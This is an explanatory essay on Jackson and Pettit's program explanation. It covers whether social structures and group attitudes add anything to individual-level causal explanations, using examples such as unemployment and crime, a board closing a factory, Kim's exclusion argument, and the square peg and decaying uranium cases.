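# Program explanation: whether social structures and group attitudes explain alongside individual causes

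## Social facts and the individuals who make them up

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed the idea of program explanation, which concerns how a fact about a society or group can help explain an event that individuals bring about. In one of their examples, a rise in crime follows a rise in unemployment.

There are two ways to explain the second rise. The structural explanation is that crime went up because unemployment went up. The individual explanation lists the particular people who lost their jobs, felt frustrated at having little money and no prospects of work, saw opportunities they had not looked for before, and turned to crime. The two do not conflict, since the people on the list are included in the unemployment figure. The dispute is over whether the structural explanation adds anything for someone who already has the list.

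Jackson and Pettit think that high unemployment helps explain a rise in crime in a way that a list of the people who committed the crimes does not. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes, they point out that if the motives and opportunities of those particular people had not changed, "the motivations of others would have done so". With so many out of work, crime was almost bound to rise, whoever committed it. Alan Garfinkel defends structural explanations differently, arguing that some why-questions have no other adequate answer.

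The link between unemployment and crime is a stipulation in this example. Whether it really exists is a question for criminologists and economists, and Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002), in *Crime Rates and Local Labor Market Opportunities in the United States*, described the earlier research on it as inconclusive. The philosophical argument does not depend on the answer. A reader who doubts the link can substitute any case in which a change in a society seems to lead to an event and particular people carry the event out.

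### What counts as a social fact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism lists many things that philosophers commonly treat as social, including organizations such as firms and churches, processes such as revolutions, statistics such as a suicide rate, norms, social roles, the density of a network, and the beliefs and desires that people ascribe to groups. Individualists would not count several of these as social. Some hold that a norm is just what individuals believe about how they should act, and that being a nurse is a property of the individual nurse. If one side treats norms as social and the other treats them as individual, they will classify the same explanation differently, and the two sides often misunderstand each other for this reason.

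An unemployment rate avoids most of the trouble, because no single person has one. But it may be too easy a case. The blog post *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023), on Understanding Society, criticizes Jackson and Pettit for drawing nearly all their examples from patterns and correlations of this kind (poverty and delinquency, economic growth and urbanization) and hardly discussing institutions. Its own example is Southwest Airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights in December 2022 after postponing an expensive software upgrade for years. That explanation depends on how a particular corporation works and the pressures on its executives, so it involves much more structure than a rate does.

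### Supervenience and realizers

The usual view is that social facts supervene on facts about individuals, which means that nothing can change at the social level without some change at the individual level. In the Encyclopedia's example, a football club cannot turn into a golf club while its members' beliefs, habits and relations to one another all stay the same. The dependence runs only one way, since the club can sign a new goalkeeper and remain the same football club.

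A social fact about a person can depend on things outside that person. Suppose that Smith raises an arm at a meeting, wanting to vote. Whether Smith has voted also depends on the meeting having a procedure that other people recognize. Someone who raises an arm with the same desire on an empty beach has not voted. Philosophers therefore usually state the thesis for whole worlds, as "global" supervenience. In the version that Epstein (2014) discusses in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology*, any two possible worlds with exactly the same pattern of individual properties, present and past, also have exactly the same pattern of social properties.

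This is a weak claim. It does not specify which individual facts go with which social facts, and, as Epstein stresses, it implies nothing about how to explain social events.

A social property's realizer is the individual-level arrangement that makes the property present on a given occasion. The realizer of the football club is a number of people who hold certain beliefs and stand in certain relations. The realizer of the rise in unemployment is a particular set of job losses, though a different set could have realized the same rise. A property that different arrangements can realize is multiply realizable, and many social properties seem to be. People in different cultures have organized churches in very different ways, and no single pattern of beliefs and relations is common to every bureaucracy or every revolution.

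However, not every difference in detail makes a different realizer. Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Shapiro: steel and aluminum corkscrews are not two different realizations of a corkscrew, because both metals do the job by being rigid. Guala's social example is a link between class and dropping out of school. Some poor families may not pay for schooling because they doubt that it will help their children find work, and others because they lack the money, and these are two realizations of the link. Whether a family is poor because of irregular work or because there is only one parent may make no difference to the link, in which case a theorist can ignore why the family is poor.

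### Why almost nobody believes in ghosts

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that social facts supervene on facts about individuals. Epstein says the main reason is that people think the only alternative is "autonomous spirits", social facts that are independent of anything people think or do. Critics often ascribe a similar view to Comte, Hegel and Marx, that a nation can develop towards a goal of its own while its members have no influence on its direction. Very few people hold this view now.

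Jackson and Pettit write, in a passage that Understanding Society reproduces, that social facts obtain largely in virtue of the beliefs, desires and similar attitudes of a number of people, together with the effects of those attitudes. So the defenders of structural explanation start from the same picture of the world as most of their opponents. According to Guala, the nearest thing the field has to a received view is that the social supervenes on the individual, but that this doesn't make individual explanations the only proper ones. The reason is multiple realizability. If no single individual-level description matches "church" or "unemployment", a theory in purely individual terms may miss a pattern that holds across all the realizers.

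The main dissenter is Epstein. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2007) argues that facts about individuals do not settle the social facts, even when combined with facts about people's local environments and practices. A later example of Epstein's, which Guala discusses at length, illustrates the claim. Starbucks is in financial trouble and underinsured. One night, while its owners, employees and accountants are all asleep, a power spike wrecks the refrigerators in a number of its shops and the milk spoils. The company's assets no longer cover its debts, so it has become insolvent, at first sight without any change in the individuals.

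Guala replies that supervenience has to hold only for the properties that social science uses to explain and predict. Economists theorize about revenue, cost and value, and standard theory takes value to depend on what people want, so on this view the refrigerator is only a trigger. The reply depends heavily on current economics, and Guala grants that a future social science might give material things a larger role.

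Who is right probably does not matter for the question about explanation. If Epstein is right, the base on which social facts supervene has to include equipment as well as people, but refrigerators and dollar bills are not, in Guala's phrase, "spooky entities". We can still ask whether the company's insolvency explains anything that the people and the equipment together do not.

### What exists, what causes, what explains

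It helps to keep three questions apart, because an answer to one of them is easily taken for an answer to another.

1. *What exists?* Is there anything to a society over and above individuals and their relations? Supervenience is the standard way of saying no.
2. *What causes?* Does the rise in unemployment itself bring about any thefts, or do only the particular job losses and the resentments that followed them?
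3. *What explains?* Which facts belong in a good explanation of the rise in crime?

People who accept supervenience can still disagree about causes. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, roughly that a sufficient lower-level cause leaves no causal role for a property that supervenes on it, suggests that only the individual-level causes count. Other philosophers resist this conclusion. The critical realist Dave Elder-Vass, for instance, points to a boss's power to fire people, which the boss has only because people stand in the relations that make up a firm.

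The second and third questions look harder to separate. Explaining an event very often means citing its causes, so a property that causes nothing would seem to have no place in the explanation. Jackson and Pettit deny that this follows. They argue that a social property can "program" for an event, meaning that its presence ensures, or makes very probable, that some individual-level cause will produce the event. On their view, such a property can belong in the causal explanation even though it does not itself produce the event.

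Methodological individualism, the view that social events are properly explained by facts about individuals, is an answer to the third question. Max Weber gave the doctrine its classic form in 1922, after his student Joseph Schumpeter had coined the name. Weber's reason was that a sociologist can understand why a person acted, because the person had a motive, but can't understand a bare correlation in the same way. Friedrich Hayek later illustrated this with an example. Someone might notice that the price of wheat moves with the date of the first frost and still not understand why, until they see that an early frost cuts the harvest, so that sellers compete less on price and buyers compete more.

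Methodological individualism comes in stricter and milder forms. J.W.N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper's, allowed "half-way" explanations, such as one that relates inflation to unemployment without mentioning anybody's reasons, and contrasted them with "rock-bottom" explanations that go down to individuals. But a half-way explanation can be true and sufficient for the purpose at hand. The sociologist Lars Udehn objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* that being able to explain something through individuals does not show that one should.

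A methodological individualist can accept that people's beliefs and desires are thoroughly social, and require only that explanations appeal to them. Atomism is the further view that people are self-contained, and an individualist doesn't have to hold it. Its best-known image comes from Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to consider men as if they had just sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, with no ties to one another.

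Jackson and Pettit defend the rival answer to the third question, explanatory ecumenism. On this view, an individual-level explanation and a structural explanation of the same event can both be good, because they give different information. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) examines the widespread assumption that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more closely it follows the detail of how an event came about. Ecumenists do not object to such detail in itself. The view that structural explanations should *replace* individual ones is much stronger, and it has few defenders today, if any.

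### The board that closes a factory

Groups raise the same problem more sharply because people describe them as having minds. Suppose a company's board resolves to close a factory, and a newspaper reports that the board did so because it judged that the factory could no longer compete. This explanation attributes a judgment to the board and implies that the board intended to close the factory. These are group attitudes, meaning beliefs, judgments, goals or intentions that people ascribe to a group itself and not merely to its individual members. Social scientists constantly give explanations of this kind, for example that a government called an early election because it believed it would win.

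Weber wrote that people talk of states and corporations "as if they were individual persons", and he had no objection to this in ordinary life. In sociology, however, he wanted such bodies treated solely as the outcome and organization of what particular persons do, because he thought only persons act from motives that anyone can understand. On this reading, "the board judged" is shorthand for facts about its directors.

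A second ground for doubt does not depend on Weber's views about understanding. A complete record of the closure would include each director's reasons, the show of hands, the chair's letter to the plant manager, and the manager locking the gates on the last day. Every event in the record would be something an individual did, with no gap where the board's judgment would be needed as a further cause.

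Pettit and the philosopher Christian List think that group attitudes survive such doubts. On his project page, *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes to groups, even though group agency has "individualistic" foundations. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that you generally can't tell what a group will conclude about a proposition from what each member thinks about it, because the group's judgments depend on the members' attitudes to a whole set of propositions taken together. The directors' opinions on closure alone may therefore not settle the board's view of it.

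*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's argument for treating the board's judgment as something over and above its members' attitudes is invalid. A group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, and its beliefs may depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions, but it does not follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about the members. This seems a fair point as far as it goes, since the group's beliefs still depend on the members' attitudes, however indirectly, and a patient enough observer might trace how.

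Even if the reduction works, perhaps this board would have closed the factory whichever directors had made up the majority, just as crime would have risen whichever people had lost their jobs. The record of who voted for what does not, on its face, include this. The board therefore raises the same difficulty as the unemployment rate. Once someone knows what each individual did and why, does the group attitude or the social structure add anything to the explanation? If it does, is the addition causal, or is it only more information about causes already listed?

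## The case for explaining only by lower-level causes

Individualists answer that citing a group attitude adds nothing to an explanation, or at most adds a convenient label for causes that a full account already includes. Some hold this because they think more detail makes an explanation better, and others because they think the individual causes leave nothing for the group to cause.

### The preference for detail

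The social theorist Jon Elster, one of the best-known defenders of methodological individualism, had practical reasons for wanting detailed explanations, but wrote in 1985 that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". The political theorist Michael Taylor agreed three years later: "A good explanation should be, amongst other things, as fine-grained as possible." Jackson and Pettit, who set out to question this assumption, quote both theorists as holding it.

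An explanation can be fine-grained in two ways. It has a *close* grain if it leaves few gaps in time between cause and effect, and a *small* grain if it deals with small units, such as people rather than companies. An hour-by-hour account of the factory's closure has a close grain but not a small one if it mentions only groups, such as the board that resolved to close the plant, the head office that stopped its orders and the logistics division that moved the machinery. "Seven directors lost faith in the factory in March, and by December it had shut" has a small grain but skips nine months. A believer in structural explanation has no reason to object to close grain, since a historian of institutions may also want every step. The dispute is over whether smaller units always make an explanation better.

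The argument that they do is short:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history.
2. An explanation of smaller grain gives better information about that history than one of larger grain.
3. So an explanation of smaller grain is a better explanation.

The first premise comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that an event's causal history is a vast structure of causes, and causes of those causes, and that explaining the event means telling someone about part of that history. The second premise, that an explanation of smaller grain contains all the information in one of larger grain, seems just as plausible. Suppose the causal history of the closure consists of what the directors and managers thought and did. We learn only the general kind of history it was from "The board judged that the factory could no longer compete", but we learn exactly what it was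 from the full record. Given supervenience, the record also determines that the board made this judgment, while the judgment doesn't determine the record. Jackson and Pettit accept the first premise but reject the second, because they think the explanation of larger grain can contain information that the other lacks.

Many ordinary cases favor the second premise, and Bradley (2018) lists several in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" is a better explanation than "Socrates died because he drank poison". Similarly, "tension cracked the concrete keystone" explains a building's collapse better than "the building was structurally unsound". The vaguer explanations are true, but they leave out what a curious person would ask next. To an individualist, "the board judged" seems vague in much the same way.

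### Kim's exclusion argument

The preference for detail only ranks explanations, so a structural explanation can still be second best. Kim's argument would be a stronger objection if it worked, because it would show that the group property is not a cause at all.

Kim aimed this argument at the view in the philosophy of mind that mental states cause bodily movements even though they are not identical with anything in the brain. It carries over to groups because people describe the two cases in nearly the same terms. For example, the Understanding Society post *Supervenience and social entities* (2011) sets Kim's statement that our mental life depends wholly on bodily processes beside the philosopher Julie Zahle's statement that social entities supervene on individuals and their actions.

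Take the moment when the plant manager locks the gates for the last time. Applied to the board, the argument runs:

1. The board's judgment supervenes on its realizer, which is a certain arrangement of directors with their opinions, votes and ways of dealing with one another.
2. That arrangement was sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the locking of the gates.
3. The judgment is not identical with the arrangement, since a different arrangement could have realized the same judgment.
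4. A sufficient lower-level cause leaves no causal work for a property that supervenes on it, unless the effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has two separate sufficient causes. This is Kim's exclusion principle.
5. The locking of the gates was not overdetermined.
6. So the board's judgment did not cause the locking of the gates.

Kim extends the argument to effects at the level of the group, such as the company's intention to sell the land. That intention also supervenes on individuals, so the board's judgment could cause it only by causing some realizer of it, that is, by getting certain directors and managers into the right states of mind. But if the earlier arrangement of directors was already sufficient for those states of mind, the exclusion principle applies again.

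This argument relies on the idea that a cause produces its effect, the way one billiard ball sets another moving. On this view, producing an effect is something like a job that one cause can finish. Kim himself often describes causes as doing work. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, the philosopher Ned Block quotes Kim on a cape whose color is sufficient by itself to make an animal angry. Kim asks what work is left for the cape's provocativeness. The question has much less force if a cause is whatever the effect depends on, because an effect can depend on several things. Philosophers who think of causes as difference-makers therefore revise the exclusion principle.

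Kim took the productive idea of causation to be perfectly intuitive. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this claim in three experiments and found little support for it. Laypeople were willing to count both a multiply realizable property and its realizer as causes. Kim could reply that the question is what causation is, not how people talk about it. Still, an argument that appeals to intuition is weaker if most people don't have the intuition.

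The closure does not fit the usual example of overdetermination, a firing squad in which two bullets arrive together and either would have killed the prisoner. Overdetermination of this kind happens now and then, but if group attitudes were extra causes in the same way, it would happen every time any group did anything, which would be an astonishing run of coincidences. Also, if one rifleman had missed, the other bullet would still have killed the prisoner, but if we take away the directors and everything they thought, no judgment of the board would remain to cause the closure. Some philosophers conclude that a property and its realizer are not rivals, so counting both as sufficient causes is harmless. An individualist will probably reply that something that automatically accompanies a cause and contributes nothing further is a cause in name only.

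The remaining option is to deny premise 3 and identify the board's judgment with the arrangement of directors. Kim chose the corresponding option for the mind. According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim was sure that there are mental causes, and so rejected the view that they are irreducible. An individualist can readily accept the same conclusion about boards. On this view, the judgment did close the factory, because on that occasion it was nothing but the directors.

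Kim paired his principle about causes with one about explanations, explanatory exclusion, under which one event cannot have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. According to *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, he thought this a plausible constraint on any view of explanation that is not wholly fictionalist or instrumentalist. However, someone who explains the closure by the board's judgment doesn't suppose the judgment was independent of the directors, so the principle by itself doesn't forbid giving both explanations. It does require an account of how the two are related, which Jackson and Pettit try to supply.

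Faller, in *Are There Really Social Causes?*, raises a worry that would remain even if Kim were wrong. Most social properties are extrinsic. Like Smith's vote, they depend partly on the surroundings. In an example from Fred Dretske, a quarter is worth 25 cents because of laws and practices far away from the coin. But a vending machine responds only to the coin's size and weight, so it would also release a soda for a fake that matched in both, or for a real quarter after the government had withdrawn quarters from use. Much the same seems true of the board, since the plant manager acted on a letter and a good enough forgery would also have closed the factory. Faller's solution is that social causation occurs at whatever level the social property is intrinsic, which is often the level of the whole society. This preserves social causes but does little to show that this particular board is one.

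### Why stop at people?

Both lines of argument also favor causes at levels below individuals, which an individualist doesn't want. Bradley imagines an Ancient Greek who asks why Socrates died. Told that it was poison, she asks which poison, and then how hemlock kills. A biologist tells her that it contains coniine, which disrupts the nervous system. A chemist adds that coniine blocks the receptors that make muscles contract, and a physicist has to explain the rest. If each answer improves on the last, the best explanation of the factory's closure is about particles rather than directors.

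The exclusion argument can likewise be repeated at lower levels. A director's belief that the factory is losing money supervenes on the director's brain, which supervenes on something smaller. Block pointed out that if every level loses its causal powers to the one below, and there is no lowest level, nothing causes anything. Kim replied that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does. But this reply supports the causal powers of groups as much as those of people, since seven directors together can pass a motion that none of them could pass alone.

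So methodological individualists need another reason to stop explanations at the level of people. Weber's reason was that only people act from motives we can understand. More recent reasons concern mechanisms and laws.

### Mechanisms and laws of action

For Elster, explaining something means showing the mechanism that produces it. He argues in *Mechanisms* (2015) that even deducing an event from a well-established general law doesn't always explain it, partly because two things can regularly occur together without one causing the other.

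Suppose a steel mill closes, and unemployment and crime in the town both go up. The mill paid most of the town's taxes, so the town lays off half its police, and people who never had jobs at the mill start breaking into shops. The newly unemployed have nothing to do with the crime. We couldn't learn this from the two rates alone, but we could learn it quickly by finding out who broke into the shops and why. Sampaio (2018), in *Laws and Mechanisms in The Human Sciences*, makes the general point that mechanisms introduce new variables, and so support causal inferences that correlations between large-scale facts cannot. The drawback is that other factors can interfere with a mechanism.

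Even critics of individualism accept the value of looking for mechanisms. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright argue that the doctrine's reductionist ambitions cannot succeed, but they think its practical advice, to work out the microfoundations of large-scale theories, is timely and important. The mill example supports this advice more than the doctrine. It shows that we may have to study individuals to find out whether unemployment leads to crime, but not that citing unemployment is a defective explanation when it does.

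A stricter demand comes from German sociology. Esser (2026), in *Theories of Middle Range*, holds that an explanation must contain at least one general law, and that there are none at the level of social structures. Even a favorite candidate, that democracies do not fight wars with one another, depends on many further assumptions. The law must therefore come from the level below, which for Esser is the level of action. A full explanation of the rise in crime would have three steps:

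1. *The logic of the situation* connects unemployment with what particular people believe and want.
2. *The logic of selection* connects those beliefs and desires with what people do. This step contains the general law, for example that people choose the action with the highest expected utility.
3. *The logic of aggregation* connects the separate actions with the crime rate.

Esser applies this to organizations and corporate actors too, which on this view have no laws of their own. "The board judged that the factory could not compete" would be at best a description that still needs explaining. But the argument assumes that explanations need laws, which many philosophers, including Elster, deny. It also assumes that expected utility theory is a law without exceptions. People depart from the theory in well-known ways, so it may be no more free of exceptions than the law about democracies.

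Other individualists put less weight on laws. Lomax, in *What's in a System?*, groups Nathalie Bulle's constitutive methodological individualism (2025) with earlier work by Popper and the sociologist Peter Hedström. All three specify the situation in which a person decides, and require social explanations to go through processes at the individual level. Lomax wants to add an account of how those processes work, in which actors hold resources, including information, decide what to do with them, and change what they and others hold by acting. For instance, a reporting line in a firm affects an employee through what they know about who is in charge and what happens to people who ignore that person.

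Lomax concludes that the relation between the large scale and the small is constitutive, not causal. A market consists of what people do, so it doesn't cause their actions. We may treat a firm as a single actor when convenient, provided we could in principle break it down into its members. This is a serious challenge to critical realists such as Elder-Vass, who hold that social structures have causal powers of their own. It is less of a challenge to Jackson and Pettit, who never claimed that a structure produces effects separately from what individuals do.

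### Bradley's compromise

But detail doesn't always seem to help. In an example of Jackson and Pettit's, a conductor is annoyed because someone in the audience coughed. The person was Bob, but anyone's cough would have been just as annoying, so mentioning him may not improve the explanation.

Bradley answers that an explanation has two parts, a *base*, which reports what happened, and a *link*, a conditional that connects the base with the event being explained. Both should be as informative as possible, where one claim is more informative than another if it entails the other but not vice versa. "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed", so the base should mention Bob. A conditional is more informative when its "if" clause is less specific. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" entails "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", so the link should leave Bob out.

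For the rise in crime, this suggests that the base is a list of the people who lost their jobs, and the link is that crime will rise if unemployment rises this much, whoever loses their job. Individualists would be right about the base, but their opponents would be right about the link, because it uses the social term "unemployment". However, a reductionist could replace "unemployment rises this much" with an enormously long list of the possible sets of job losses, joined by "or". Bradley is officially neutral between the two versions of the link, but doubts that replacing the list with a single word improves the explanation.

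Group attitudes may do worse than unemployment here. Bradley thinks terms defined by their effects make poor links, as in Molière's joke that a drug puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power". If an intention to close a factory is defined as a state that leads a group to close it, we learn very little by citing the intention. The board's judgment that the factory couldn't compete is a better case, because a board with the same judgment might have bought new machines instead.

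If the base should always contain more detail, the compromise also implies that adding that Socrates held the cup in his left hand improves the explanation of his death. Bradley accepts this awkward consequence. Someone who believed that a deity gives the antidote to everyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand would need to know about the left hand to understand why Socrates died. Since any detail could matter to someone with certain background beliefs, any detail makes the explanation objectively better, and it only seems otherwise because people don't want to hear more than they need. This is consistent, but it commits an individualist who prefers the directors to the board on these grounds to saying that the color of the directors' ties also improves the explanation of why the factory closed.

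## How a property can matter without producing anything

Jackson and Pettit agree with Kim that a higher-level property usually doesn't produce anything, and that whatever does produce the effect lies at a lower level. They deny only that this excludes the higher-level property from causal explanations. They developed the idea in *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988), to defend explanations of behavior by beliefs, and extended it to properties in general in *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990).

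### Four assumptions that leave only physics

The 1990 paper concerns the properties of causes as well as the causes themselves. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, gives an everyday example of the difference. Most mornings John greets Jane when he gets to work, and today his hello is much jauntier than usual. Jane replies as she always does, but is also surprised. The greeting caused both the reply and the surprise, but its jauntiness was relevant only to the surprise, because Jane would have replied to a glum hello too.

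Jackson and Pettit start from four assumptions about such properties, each of which looks harmless:

1. A causal explanation has to direct us to a property that is causally relevant to the event.
2. One way for a property to be causally relevant is to be causally efficacious. An efficacious property is one in virtue of which the effect occurs, at least in part. An instance of it helps to produce the effect, and does so because it is an instance of that property.
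3. A property F is *not* efficacious in producing an effect if three conditions hold together:
   - there is a distinct property G such that F is efficacious only if G is;
   - the instance of F does not help to produce the instance of G, so the two are not successive causes;
   - the instance of F does not combine with the instance of G to help produce the effect, so the two are not joint causes.
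4. A property is causally relevant only if it is efficacious.

The conditions about successive and joint causes keep the test from ruling out ordinary causes. Suppose a spark sets fire to a curtain and the curtain sets fire to the house. The spark's heat contributed to the house fire only because the curtain's did, but the spark is still a genuine cause because it lit the curtain. Or suppose two people push a car that neither could move alone. Each push works only if the other does, but both are genuine causes because they combine. A property fails the test if it could get its efficacy only from another property that it neither produced nor added anything to.

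The "only if" in "F is efficacious only if G is" has to mean that F's efficacy depends on G's. If it meant merely that F is never efficacious unless G is, two properties that always occurred together could each rule out the other as a cause, leaving nothing to produce the effect. Jackson and Pettit seem to need the stronger claim that F's efficacy would have to come from G's, while G's would not have to come from F's.

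Together, the four assumptions confine causal explanation to basic physics. For nearly any property that a biologist or an economist might cite, there is some lower-level property on which its efficacy would have to depend, and the two are neither successive nor joint causes. So the higher-level property is not efficacious, and if only efficacious properties are relevant, it has no place in a causal explanation. The same reasoning applies to the lower-level property, and to the one below that, until we reach whatever properties the most fundamental physics deals with.

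Hardly anyone can accept this conclusion. It would mean that nobody has ever causally explained a famine, a headache or a broken window, since nobody has ever explained one in terms of fundamental particles. At least one of the assumptions must be false.

### The peg and the flask

Before choosing which one to give up, we can check that the conditions for inefficacy apply to familiar explanations. One of Jackson and Pettit's cases comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the version that Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, takes from the 1988 paper, a rigid surface has two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A rigid cubical peg, one inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one.

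The natural explanation is that the peg is square and the hole is round. The diagonal of a one-inch square is about 1.41 inches, so even if the peg is perfectly centered, each corner overlaps the edge of the hole by about a fifth of an inch. But it is not obvious that the squareness stops the peg. In any actual attempt, the peg stops because certain small parts of it press against certain small parts of the surface, and those parts are impenetrable.

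- Squareness could be efficacious here only if the impenetrability of those parts was.
- Squareness didn't make those parts impenetrable. The same material would be just as hard in a round peg.
- Squareness didn't exert an extra force of its own alongside them.

So squareness is not efficacious by Jackson and Pettit's conditions. The lower-level property that blocks the peg is the impenetrability of the particular parts that overlap, rather than hardness in general. Once those parts are in contact and will not give way, the shape of the rest of the peg contributes nothing further to blocking it. Squareness and hardness are therefore not joint causes, even though a square peg of soft clay would squeeze through.

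In a similar example, someone boils water in a closed glass flask, and the flask cracks. We explain the crack by the water's being at boiling point. In Jackson and Pettit's telling, a molecule breaks the glass by hitting it at a certain place with enough momentum to break a bond. (A real flask cracks under a vast number of impacts, but the argument is the same for a particular set of impacts.) The temperature could be efficacious only if the molecule's momentum was. But the temperature didn't cause the molecule to move, because the molecule's motion is part of what the temperature consists in. Nor did it act on the glass alongside the molecule. So the temperature is not efficacious either.

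Yet "because the peg was square" and "because the water was boiling" are obviously good explanations, and they look causal. Philosophers who think of causes as difference-makers would call the conditions for inefficacy too strict. Jackson and Pettit keep the conditions and reject the fourth assumption, that a property is relevant only if it is efficacious.

### Programming

Their central example is a piece of uranium that emits radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. Since a uranium atom decays by emitting radiation, a later effect makes the point clearer. Suppose a detector sensitive enough to register any decay in the sample starts clicking. A gram of uranium-238 contains more than a billion trillion atoms, and about 12,000 of them decay every second. The decay of those particular atoms sets off the detector.

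The property of having some decaying atoms does not cause the clicking. It could do so only if the decay of these particular atoms did, and it neither causes nor assists their decay. But it is still relevant, because if some atoms are decaying, a property must be present that will cause the clicking, whether that is the decay of these atoms or of others.

Jackson and Pettit say that the property *programs* for the effect, by analogy with a computer program. A program that sorts names ensures that the machine puts Adams before Baker, but everything that happens in the machine is electrical, and another machine could run the same program with different circuits. We can explain why Adams came first by citing the program, without knowing anything about the circuits.

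*Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) points out that the computer analogy makes programming properties seem to bring the lower-level properties into play causally, which is not what Pettit means. A stored program physically affects what the circuits do next, but the fact that some atoms are decaying does not make any atom decay. If it did, that fact and the atom's decay would be successive causes, and the fact would be efficacious after all. Programming in Pettit's sense also requires no programmer, since nobody had to arrange for the uranium to work this way.

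In *The Common Mind* (1993), Pettit gave three conditions for a property to program for an effect. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Whenever the higher-level property is present, one or another of a range of lower-level properties is present too, and the connection between them is not causal.
2. All or most of the lower-level properties in this range would generally produce an effect of that kind in the circumstances.
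3. The lower-level property that is actually present does produce the effect.

The requirement that the lower-level property actually produce the effect rules out some false explanations. Suppose the uranium is decaying as usual, but a loose wire makes the detector click before any of the radiation arrives. The decay would have been enough to cause a click, but it isn't why the detector clicked.

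*Beyond Program Explanation* asks how one property can ensure the presence of another without causing it, and argues that if the two properties have separate instances, the most natural way to understand "ensures" is causal. The examples suggest different answers. For the uranium, the connection is logical, since some atoms cannot be decaying unless particular atoms are. For the peg, the connection is geometrical. A one-inch square cannot fit inside a one-inch circle, so wherever someone places the peg over the hole, part of it will overlap the surface. For the flask, the connection is statistical. When water is that hot, it is practically certain that some molecule will strike the glass hard enough.

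*Beyond Program Explanation* also notes that, unlike in the uranium example, neither the peg's squareness nor the water's boiling programs for its own realizer. The realizer of the water's temperature is the motion of all the molecules in the flask, but only some of those molecules break the glass. Likewise, the realizer of the peg's squareness is the arrangement of the whole peg, but only the parts that overlap the surface stop it. Pettit's example of an eraser is closer to the usual picture in the philosophy of mind. The eraser's elasticity programs for its bending by ensuring that the eraser has some suitable molecular structure, which both realizes the elasticity and produces the bend. So the property that produces an effect is not always the realizer of the property that programs for it.

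### What a program explanation adds

A *process explanation* identifies the causes actually at work, while a *program explanation* cites a programming property. The process explanation of the detector's click is that these particular atoms decayed, which is how things actually went. The program explanation is that some atoms were decaying, and from it we learn something about how things would have gone otherwise. If other atoms had decayed instead of these, the detector would still have clicked.

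This makes Jackson and Pettit's reply to the preference for detail more precise. A list of the decaying atoms is more detailed than "some atoms were decaying", and entails it. But we can't learn from the list alone whether it mattered which atoms were decaying. The detector might respond only to atoms near the surface, for example, and someone with the complete list could still not know this.

A physicist could describe every particle in the peg and the surface and deduce from the laws of physics that the peg can get through only by the square hole. Demeter follows Jackson and Pettit in holding that the geometrical explanation would still provide information that the physicist's explanation leaves out. The deduction covers only this peg, with these particles, while the geometry applies equally to rigid pegs of oak, steel or ice. The physicist could repeat the calculation for every other kind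 of peg, but that would add information about what would have happened with other realizers, which is what a program explanation provides.

Jackson and Pettit make an exception for properties like fragility. Suppose that a glass breaks when someone knocks it off a table, and we explain this by saying that it was fragile. Fragility does program for the breaking, because a fragile glass must have some internal structure that gives way under a blow. But to be fragile just *is* to have some property or other that leads to breaking under a blow. So the information that the glass would still have broken if a different structure had made it fragile is true by definition. Someone who already knows the process explanation, that the bonds in this glass were too weak for an impact of this size, learns nothing more from hearing that the glass was fragile. (The explanation can still be useful to someone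 who doesn't know the process. It tells them that the glass was unusually easy to break, so that there need not have been anything unusual about the blow.)

Beebee's argument about causation helps show why the exception matters. She thinks that if we count both a disposition and its underlying structure as causally relevant, we count the same thing twice. One reason is that whenever anything happens, we can make up a disposition to do exactly that in exactly those circumstances. Beebee's pillowcases, hanging on a line, have the disposition to move exactly as they are now moving when hung just as they are in just this wind. This disposition would meet Pettit's conditions, because any structure that gave the pillowcases the disposition would, by definition, make them move that way. But nobody would say the disposition explains why they are moving.

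Beebee extends the argument to functional properties, which philosophers define by their typical causes and effects. She invents the property of being a "letter-maker", which something has, roughly, when it is in a state that typically results from her being at the computer and typically makes a letter appear on the screen. Her cat Fang has this property while standing on the "k" key, but being a letter-maker is surely not what makes the "k" appear. Yet functionalists define pain in much the same way, as a state that typically results from damage to the body and typically leads to avoidance and complaints.

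Jackson and Pettit designed their model partly for states that functionalists define by their effects, so they need some way to distinguish beliefs from fragility. One difference is that a belief's definition does not mention most of the actions the belief helps to explain. The belief that it is raining leads one person to pick up an umbrella and another to cancel a picnic, depending on what else they want and believe. It isn't true by definition that the first person would still have picked up an umbrella if their brain had realized the belief differently. But the difference looks like a matter of degree, since citing a state adds less to a process explanation when the state's definition includes more of the effect.

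### Whose cough annoyed the conductor?

Jackson and Pettit's 1988 paper contains a test for whether a property programs for an effect. In their example, Bob's cough annoyed the conductor. They say that whether the conductor was annoyed because *somebody* coughed depends on whether anyone's cough would have been annoying.

Suppose the conductor hates all noise during the slow movement. Then it didn't matter that the cough came from Bob, and "somebody coughed" is causally relevant. Now suppose instead that the conductor and Bob fell out years ago, and that the conductor wouldn't have minded a cough from anyone else. Somebody still coughed, and that cough still caused the annoyance. But someone who explains the annoyance by saying that somebody coughed has missed that it mattered who coughed, and will wrongly expect a cough from anyone else to annoy the conductor too.

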